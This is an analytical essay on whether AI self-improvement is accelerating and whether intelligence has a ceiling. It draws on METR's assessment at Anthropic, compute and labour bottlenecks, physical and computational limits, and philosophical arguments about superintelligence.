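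Human labour may limit how much AI can speed up research. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI makes that part instantaneous, she can get at most twice as much done until AI helps with the other half. Anthropic reported that its staff contributed eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code were as good as the old, the eightfold increase would imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under standard economic assumptions. Some of his colleagues disagree with those assumptions.

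METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a more direct measurement from an experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A newer model can evidently speed up human researchers a lot, at least on a task with a clear score.

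Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and better AI does not automatically supply more of it. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how well research labour can substitute for this compute, using data from four leading AI companies. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is high if a company can easily make up for less of one input with more of the other. In their baseline model it was about 2.6, which would mean that a large workforce of AI researchers could keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips. Their other model, which accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading models do, gave a value of about zero, which would mean that more labour is no use without more compute, and vice versa.

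The same data thus support opposite conclusions about whether limited compute would stop self-improvement from accelerating. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that settling this requires better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly vary how much labour and compute they give research teams. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

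Training compute could be a further limit, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing. A loop running on fixed hardware would then hit a ceiling, which more chips would raise. But even on fixed hardware there may be no such ceiling. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they always expected to have more compute, whereas an AI working with a fixed amount would have good reason to look for other kinds.

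AI will probably also help with some parts of research more than others. Suppose training consists of two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can help with the other process too. Some parts also have low ceilings. If a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as efficient on that chip.

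A contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible provides some evidence of such a spurt. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first but gained little more once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, so running an AI for longer was a poor substitute for having a better one. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent improvement, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

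Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects self-improvement to be "lossy", with friction at each stage using up some of the gains. These losses compound. If better algorithms, better models and better research tools each passed on only 80 per cent of their potential benefit, about half would remain after all three stages. This is a good reason to doubt that progress will explode, but even with half the gains lost, AI can still improve well past human level, though more slowly.

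The philosopher Toby Ord has drawn attention to the time each generation takes. Suppose that each AI is 1.5 times as capable as the one before. If every generation takes six months, capability grows at a steady 2.25-fold a year. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into 30 months. But a training run can't be arbitrarily short. If no generation can take less than two months, the acceleration ends after about 20 months, and capability then grows steadily at about 11-fold a year. A minimum generation time would therefore rule out an infinite explosion, but growth could still be extremely fast.

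Revenue, by contrast, can speed up progress, because more capable AI earns more and companies can spend the income on chips and data. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Such growth can accelerate progress even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone, as long as companies can build what they can pay for. Local opposition can prevent them from building, and in the United States it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

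Two of the people who wrote the economics paper conclude in a piece for METR that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use published figures to make a rough estimate of what self-improvement needs to sustain itself. On past trends, gaining one point on the Epoch index without more compute takes algorithms that are about 15 per cent better. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so that 1 per cent more effort has supported 1 per cent better algorithms. Each point gained must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the loop to continue unaided.

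The recent productivity gain seems to be about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and a gain of 9 per cent per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. But this is an average over the whole period, and the paper suggests that the value of each point has been rising, so the loop could cross the threshold soon.

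The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger, but these figures suggest a factor of less than two. The inputs are uncertain enough to produce either answer. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, also thinks it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. Even a true fourfold gain for staff would raise total research effort less than fourfold, because experiments also take compute.

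The table repeats the calculation with different inputs. The second and third rows assume a labour elasticity of 0.55 in research, a figure from Greenblatt's own model. The last column uses unrounded figures.

| Change to the estimate | Needed per point | Repaid per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 1.8 times |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour | 15% | 5% | 3.2 times |
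| The gain is twofold and applies only to labour | 15% | 2.4% | 6.5 times |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 42% | 9% | 4.8 times |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | Already strong enough |

The fairly ordinary assumption that AI had doubled researchers' productivity is therefore enough to put the answer within Naam's range. The last row points the other way and is not far-fetched. Its tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

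Research effort may also be growing much faster than it used to. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If the same progress in algorithms required faster-growing effort, the threshold would be higher than 15 per cent. For now, the formula is more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for determining which side of the threshold they are on.

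### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access, gives outsiders their best view yet of the self-improvement loop inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

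METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

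When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the recent gains look larger than they were. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks unreleased internal models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He notes that the public models alone could fit that pattern.

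Faster progress does not have to come from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two straight lines fitted the data best, with a jump between them and a steeper slope for the reasoning models. A new training method could produce that pattern without AI speeding up its own development.

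METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubling at Anthropic. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. But AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described only "signs of life" that it might do so soon.

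*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the finding most relevant to a ceiling, which is that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for conclusions that depend on the redacted material. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

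In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on researchers. She works for METR but had no part in the assessment. Her calculation has four steps:

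1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, a given speed-up requires the square of that speed-up in labour.
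3. AI must therefore have multiplied research labour by somewhere between four and nine.
4. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so the figure needed after several months of it might be about ten.

Cotra considers the result very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold. Her last step also means that AI's contribution must keep increasing to sustain the doubled pace, because human labour is growing no faster than before. For progress to accelerate, AI's contribution must increase even faster.

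For the same reason, METR's result does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold of 1. A large one-off boost from AI could double the pace for a year even if the loop were too weak to sustain that pace. The threshold also applies only when a company's outside inputs are fixed, and Anthropic's were not.

### How much of the acceleration was compute?

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company also uses compute to test research ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this compute deserves much of the credit that METR gives to AI. He uses Greenblatt's equation:

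software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, and a sensible company will give them more compute to test them. If compute also doubles, progress doubles, because the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1. The extra labour alone would have raised progress by only 46 per cent. On this accounting, 55 per cent of the credit goes to AI's labour and 45 per cent to research compute. Applying these shares to METR's figure of 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to compute.

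The argument assumes that Anthropic could get the extra compute without paying ever higher prices. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli thinks this is probably false. If compute gets more expensive as the company uses more, it will add less, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. But by his calculation, the price of each additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute before AI's share reached 80 per cent.

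Some of this disagreement is about whether to credit the effects of the extra compute to AI. One could fairly do so, since the compute was worth having only because AI had produced more ideas to test. The choice matters little for predicting Anthropic's next year, provided that the company can keep adding chips, but it matters a great deal for self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition has to continue without more chips.

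Tadepalli's argument also weakens the case for a tenfold gain in labour. In the simplest version of his equation, doubling software progress takes a 3.5-fold gain in labour if research compute stays the same, but only a twofold gain if compute also doubles. His argument might also explain METR's finding on bottlenecks, because a shortage of compute for experiments may not have shown up when Anthropic could buy more or move it from other uses. If so, limits on research compute could slow the loop considerably, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours regulations that impose such limits.

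### How past forecasts have done

Theory and measurement leave a wide range of possible futures, so it helps to know who has predicted recent progress well. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who had assumed that the advances these leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

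Todd's own forecasts were better than most, but they were also too slow. In March 2025, he estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. Many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype, but AI progressed faster than he estimated.

This record should lower our confidence in predictions that AI is about to stall, since many people who expected slow progress have recently been wrong. It is weaker evidence about a ceiling, because extending a trend works well until something stops the trend, and 18 months of success can't show where that will happen.

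At least one forecast has been too fast. In 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in a preliminary update in July. At 65 per cent, the transition to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expect growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would delay the transition further unless AI's contribution to research made up the difference.

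## Where a limit on intelligence could lie

We can't tell from a trend where it will stop, so people who expect a ceiling often look for one in something more fundamental, such as the energy that computing needs, the design of brains, the mathematics of hard problems or the nature of understanding. Limits of all these kinds exist, but a limit would put the ceiling near human level only if it were close to what people can already do and machines had no way round it.

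### Energy and the brain

The best-known physical limit on computing is a bound that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A bit is a choice between 0 and 1. To erase one, a device forces it to a fixed value regardless of which value it held before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the lost disorder to simply vanish, so the device must pass it to its surroundings as heat. The minimum is

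energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature (310 kelvin), the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) notes that an experiment confirmed the bound in 2012.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Given the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, a device with the same power supply and temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

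Most estimates of the brain's computation are far lower. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At one to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, that gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 are needed.

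Landauer's figure is about seven million times Carlsmith's 10^15, but an arithmetic operation usually erases more than one bit. An ideal 20-watt computer using today's circuit designs could perform about 10^19 operations a second, still 10,000 times Carlsmith's figure.

Other researchers get very different results. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's maximum at 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second and assumes that each erases 128 bits. By that estimate, the brain's computing and communication use 1.26 times the minimum energy. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, considers a model in which a neuron loses about one bit of information each time it fires. The whole brain would then lose about 10^11 bits a second, and its 20-watt power use would be roughly 70 billion times the minimum.

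The two estimates differ so much because they count different events inside a neuron as operations. According to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), one nerve impulse uses enough energy to erase 7.8 billion bits. Nobody knows how much of that energy contributes to thinking.

On the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to its physical limits, while *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects his analysis of its energy use. Even Cannell doesn't conclude that energy would hold AI back. He estimates that an AI the size of a brain could run on about a kilowatt with existing chips if people knew the right algorithms. That is about 100 times the power he thinks the brain needs, but he points out that human workers already cost at least 10,000 times as much as the energy they use.

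Even with a precise figure for the brain, we could infer little about a ceiling, because nobody knows how to convert bit erasures into intelligence. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a system's intelligence is at most α × N, where N is the number of irreversible operations and α is the useful intelligence each one yields. Landauer's bound limits N for a given supply of energy, but not α. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person's brain performs an enormous number of operations in that hour, but very few of them contribute to the sorting.

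Carlsmith compares studying the brain to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

A machine can also use more power than the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts uses a million times as much, and its chips could become more efficient. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy of one switching operation in a modern computer at about 10^−17 joules, roughly 3,500 times Landauer's minimum at room temperature. Computers that never erase information could in theory avoid this minimum, though nobody knows when they might become practical.

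Past attempts to predict AI's limits from its energy use have been inaccurate. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss, to whom Sandberg was replying, calculated that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that matching the brain's energy efficiency would take about 120 years. The world generates less than 4 terawatts of electricity on average, and AI now does a good deal of skilled professional work using a small fraction of that.

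### What holds human brains back

Human brains face several constraints unrelated to Landauer's bound. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes many of them. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. An adult's brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, and a newborn's brain uses 65 per cent.

In a bigger brain, signals also have further to travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons. Doubling an axon's width makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster and doubles its energy use. Packing the neurons closer together would require thinner axons, which become unreliable. An axon carries signals by opening tiny channels in its surface, and heat sometimes opens one by accident. In a very thin axon, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably send about six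 false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

Most of these limits on brains don't apply to machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that axons carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, while computers can communicate at the speed of light. In five milliseconds, a nerve impulse travels 60 centimetres and a light signal travels 1,500 kilometres. A computer the size of a warehouse can therefore exchange signals between its parts faster than a brain can. Bostrom adds that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes about two billion cycles a second.

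People also have only one lifetime to learn. They take in information slowly, forget much of it, and usually spend 20 years or more reaching the frontier of a scientific field. Their successors have to start from the beginning. A developer can train an AI on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and keep the trained model indefinitely.

The trade-off between energy, noise and size applies to computer chips too. In a small enough transistor, the presence or absence of a single atom can change how it behaves. But engineers can switch to a different technology, whereas evolution has to modify the parts it already has. The brain circuits of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic arrangement for tasks such as vision and navigation, which suggests that evolution may have little left to improve in them. That limit would apply only to what can be built from neurons.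 Even for brains, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that he expects diminishing returns instead of a hard limit.

### Ceilings set by the task

Some limits come from the task, so they apply equally to brains and machines. Chess has one, because no player can do better than perfect play. Weather forecasting may have another, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors in the forecast.

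The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurement can't extend forecasts without limit, because errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. In a simple version of the argument, each halving of the smallest feature that instruments can measure adds only 0.63 times as much forecasting time as the previous halving. If the first halving adds five days, any number of halvings can't add more than 5 / (1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days, in total.

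Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasts of particular days at about two weeks, but it may be higher. In 2025, Vonich and Hakim tested it with GraphCast, an AI weather model, in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts fitted what had happened, and the forecasts then kept some skill beyond 30 days. No forecaster could have known those starting conditions in advance, and AI weather models may underestimate how fast tiny errors grow. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the two-week limit, but it shows that even a well-studied ceiling is hard to locate.

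Mathematics allows more certainty, because researchers can sometimes prove that no method can beat a given limit. A recent example is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly, including when they train and run AI models. The ordinary method for two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. Any method has to fill in the n² numbers of the result, so the exponent cannot be lower than 2, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true minimum.

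*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how the best known exponent fell. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the work grows when n doubles.

| Method | Year | Exponent | Growth in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 3 | 8 times |
| Volker Strassen's | 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best found by people | 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
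| Found by OpenAI's AI | 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better. Progress had almost stopped before AI took up the problem. Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) quotes a computer scientist who called the improvements since 1987 small and "extremely difficult to obtain". An observer at that time could reasonably have guessed that the minimum was near 2.37.

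The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some method beats 9/4. It then uses that method to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Another proof shows that such networks have a minimum size. The shrinking would take them below that minimum, so no such method can exist.

Before the November proof appeared, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam had shown that OpenAI's type of argument could not do better than 9/4. Their result left open whether a different type of argument could. The November proof ruled that out, which made 9/4 a ceiling on the task itself.

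This ceiling lay not far beyond the human record. People had already covered about 84 per cent of the distance from 3 to 2.25. For grids with a million rows, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by a factor of about five if we ignore fixed overhead, which is probably large enough to make the method useless in practice. Superhuman ability therefore fully answered a famous question but made computing little faster.

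AI has found the minimum number of steps for other tasks too. Since the 1960s, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, had needed about N × log N steps for a signal of N numbers. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI reduced this to roughly N × √(log N), again with a proof that nothing lower is possible. For a signal of a million numbers, this is again only about a four- or fivefold improvement before fixed overhead.

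Some problems require much more computation, even with the best possible algorithm. The permanent of an n×n matrix is a sum of products of its entries, like the determinant but without the minus signs. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than n², n³ or any other fixed power of n. That minimum would also apply to a superintelligence that used only those operations.

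### Limits that people had only assumed

For many other problems, computer scientists have believed, without proof, that no fast method exists. They based much of this belief on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a long list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, and the task is to find out whether any combination of values satisfies them all. There are 2^n combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. The hypothesis said that even the best method must take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, a minimum that grows by a fixed factor with each extra variable.

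In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis by finding a method whose factor shrinks towards 1 as the puzzle grows. A Claude model found another such method, which Anthropic published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Many other results showed that a particular problem is hard if the hypothesis is true. One such problem is finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that these results have lost their support, though the problems may still turn out to be hard. The new method gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities.

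The refutation has little immediate practical value. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables or conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. But people can no longer use the hypothesis to argue that AI must stall because its work is exponentially hard.

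A bigger open question is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). If P equals NP and someone found a practical method, a computer could find any reasonably short proof that a proof checker would accept. The self-improvement loop would then become much more powerful wherever there is a checker, and much of today's encryption would fail. If P does not equal NP, some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved efficiently by any method, even by a superintelligence.

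Most researchers believe that P and NP are different. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes the blogger had written about two years earlier on the reasons for this belief. One reason was that many people had looked for a fast method and failed, which the notes called "not mathematical evidence". That caution looks wise now. When OpenAI released its first large batch of results in October, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) said that none of them brought an answer to P versus NP any closer. By late November, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ was "not far". Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (2026) described speculation about unreleased results.

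A proof that P and NP differ would not put a ceiling near human level. It would concern the hardest cases of a problem as they grow without limit, and people face the same limit as machines. Even if no efficient method solves every case, one method can be far better than another on the cases that matter. Existing software solves many practical logic puzzles with millions of variables, which no person could do by hand.

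### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch argues on philosophical grounds that machines can never surpass people in intelligence the way people surpass mice. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he says that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood.

Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also carry out any program, one step at a time. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is similarly all-or-nothing, and that people have it. An AI could think faster and remember more, but people could use their own machines to gain speed and memory too. He compares believing that some things can be understood only by a higher kind of mind to believing in the supernatural.

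It is well established that a person with enough time and memory could carry out the steps of any program, but not that the person would then understand it. If an AI's thinking takes 10^15 operations a second and a person performs one operation a second, the person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the AI's thought. The person would then have the AI's answer but might have no idea what it meant.

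Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, considers a related kind of universality, which he defines as a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He gives several reasons to doubt that it exists:

- No animal has it. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they work at it, and people may have a limit of the same kind further up.
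- AI programs that were meant to improve themselves had always run out of steam.
- A learner needs built-in assumptions to learn quickly, and these make it less general.

Hall still thinks universality probably exists. His main reason is that science has no apparent limit on what it can learn, even though every scientist has one. If people can build a human-level AI, they can build one that imitates the whole scientific community, and that AI would be universal even if no single person is. He suspects the average person falls just short of the threshold for universality.

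Recent mathematics gives Deutsch some support. Within days of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, two researchers posted simpler proofs. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, did something similar for matrix multiplication within a month. People can evidently understand at least some of what AI discovers. But they had been looking for a better exponent since 1969 without finding this one, so the ability to understand an idea is very different from the ability to find it first.

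Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory alone would make a great difference. Hall calculates that a human-level AI running 1,000 times as fast as a person could read a book in a second, complete a university course in 10 minutes, and research and write a book in two or three hours. At that speed, a 40-year career would take about 15 days. Experiments would not speed up to match, so an AI would gain much less in chemistry than in mathematics.

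More memory may change which ideas a mind can find, as well as how quickly it works. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once and knows one or two fields well, so she will rarely make the kind of connection between fields that led to several of AI's results in mathematics. She would also need almost three years to read the long version of the Riemann proof once, at two minutes a page for eight hours a day.

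The universality argument is therefore compatible with superintelligence, which here means only machines that are far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Hall's version even implies that a universal mind could keep improving itself without ever reaching a ceiling.

### Minds and their surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that a single mind could keep increasing its intelligence. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A child who grew up without other people would not learn to speak, let alone design computers. Most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions that earlier generations left behind.

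Chollet argues that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve anything extraordinary, because their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. In his view, civilisation improves itself, but no individual designs a mind better than their own. He adds that science has advanced at a fairly steady pace despite enormous growth in the number of scientists and the power of their tools, because each discovery makes the next one harder. On this view, AI would become one more tool in that process.

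Yudkowsky replied the same year, in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*, that brains matter as well as surroundings, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not become an engineer. He also disputed Chollet's use of a theorem that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible world. The real world is far more ordered than a typical possible one, so a method that exploits this order can do better at almost everything.

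Chollet is surely right that a brilliant mind in an empty room would achieve little, and AI faces a similar problem in the many jobs for which data is scarce. But an AI starts with much of what civilisation has written down, and companies are connecting it to more of the tools people use. If people are limited more by their surroundings than by their brains, an AI with better surroundings could outperform them even if its mind were no better than theirs.

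His claim about steady progress is also hard to reconcile with the burst of results in mathematics in 2026. The burst may not last or spread to experimental sciences, but it shows that a new kind of researcher can change the pace of a field even after the easiest discoveries have been made.

### How much room lies above people

Bostrom, Chalmers and Yudkowsky think that human minds occupy a small part of the range of possible intelligence. Bostrom argues that people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because evolution raised intelligence gradually and civilisation began as soon as a species was clever enough to start one. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the upper limit.

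Yudkowsky's evidence is a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose lines separated several million years ago, a short time for evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have the same general design, but that difference was enough for people to go to the Moon while chimpanzees became an endangered species. If returns to intelligence were shrinking rapidly near human level, the last part of the evolution toward human brains should have brought very little.

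Culture could account for much of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which weakens the comparison. People with brains about as large as ours lived for more than 200,000 years before anyone farmed. A small improvement in the ability to learn from others might have let knowledge accumulate over generations, and this would bring huge gains only once. AI already has access to that knowledge, so it could not repeat the jump. The long delay before farming also weakens Bostrom's argument a little, since civilisation evidently needed something besides clever individuals.

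The differences among people are evidence against a limit at human level. John von Neumann's brain was made of the same kind of cells as anyone else's and ran on about the same amount of energy, but very few people could have done his work. A limit on intelligence would have to lie at or above the level of the best human in every field, and it would be a strange coincidence if the laws of nature made exactly that level the maximum. This argument isn't proof, and it doesn't show how difficult it would be to build a better mind.

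In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that greater intelligence is possible, but doubts that AI will keep growing more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond people. He thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and that the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom don't supply it. He gives several reasons to expect slower growth, including that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop improvements in hardware. He also argues that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting.

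Thorstad's best example is the computer chip. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. He is right that this counts against effortless growth. But the number of transistors on a chip grew more than a millionfold over the same four decades, so progress can stay fast even as ideas get much harder to find. The chip industry got its extra researchers by hiring more people as it grew, whereas self-improving AI would have to supply the extra effort itself.

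The recent acceleration at Anthropic is early evidence of the kind Thorstad asks for, but a doubled pace over a year is far less than the sustained growth he doubts. If he is right, superintelligence may arrive decades later than the most confident forecasters expect. His argument doesn't require AI to stop near human level, because even the slow, steady gains he thinks more likely would eventually take it past people, as they did in chess.

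## What groups of human-level minds can do

Even if something kept every AI near human level, it would limit only what each could do alone. Companies regularly design airliners, which no single engineer could design, without employing anyone of superhuman intelligence.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the book, summarises:

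- **Speed superintelligence** does what a person can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many lesser minds working together. It is especially good at work that splits into parts, and it improves when someone adds more minds or organises them better.
- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, without necessarily thinking any faster.

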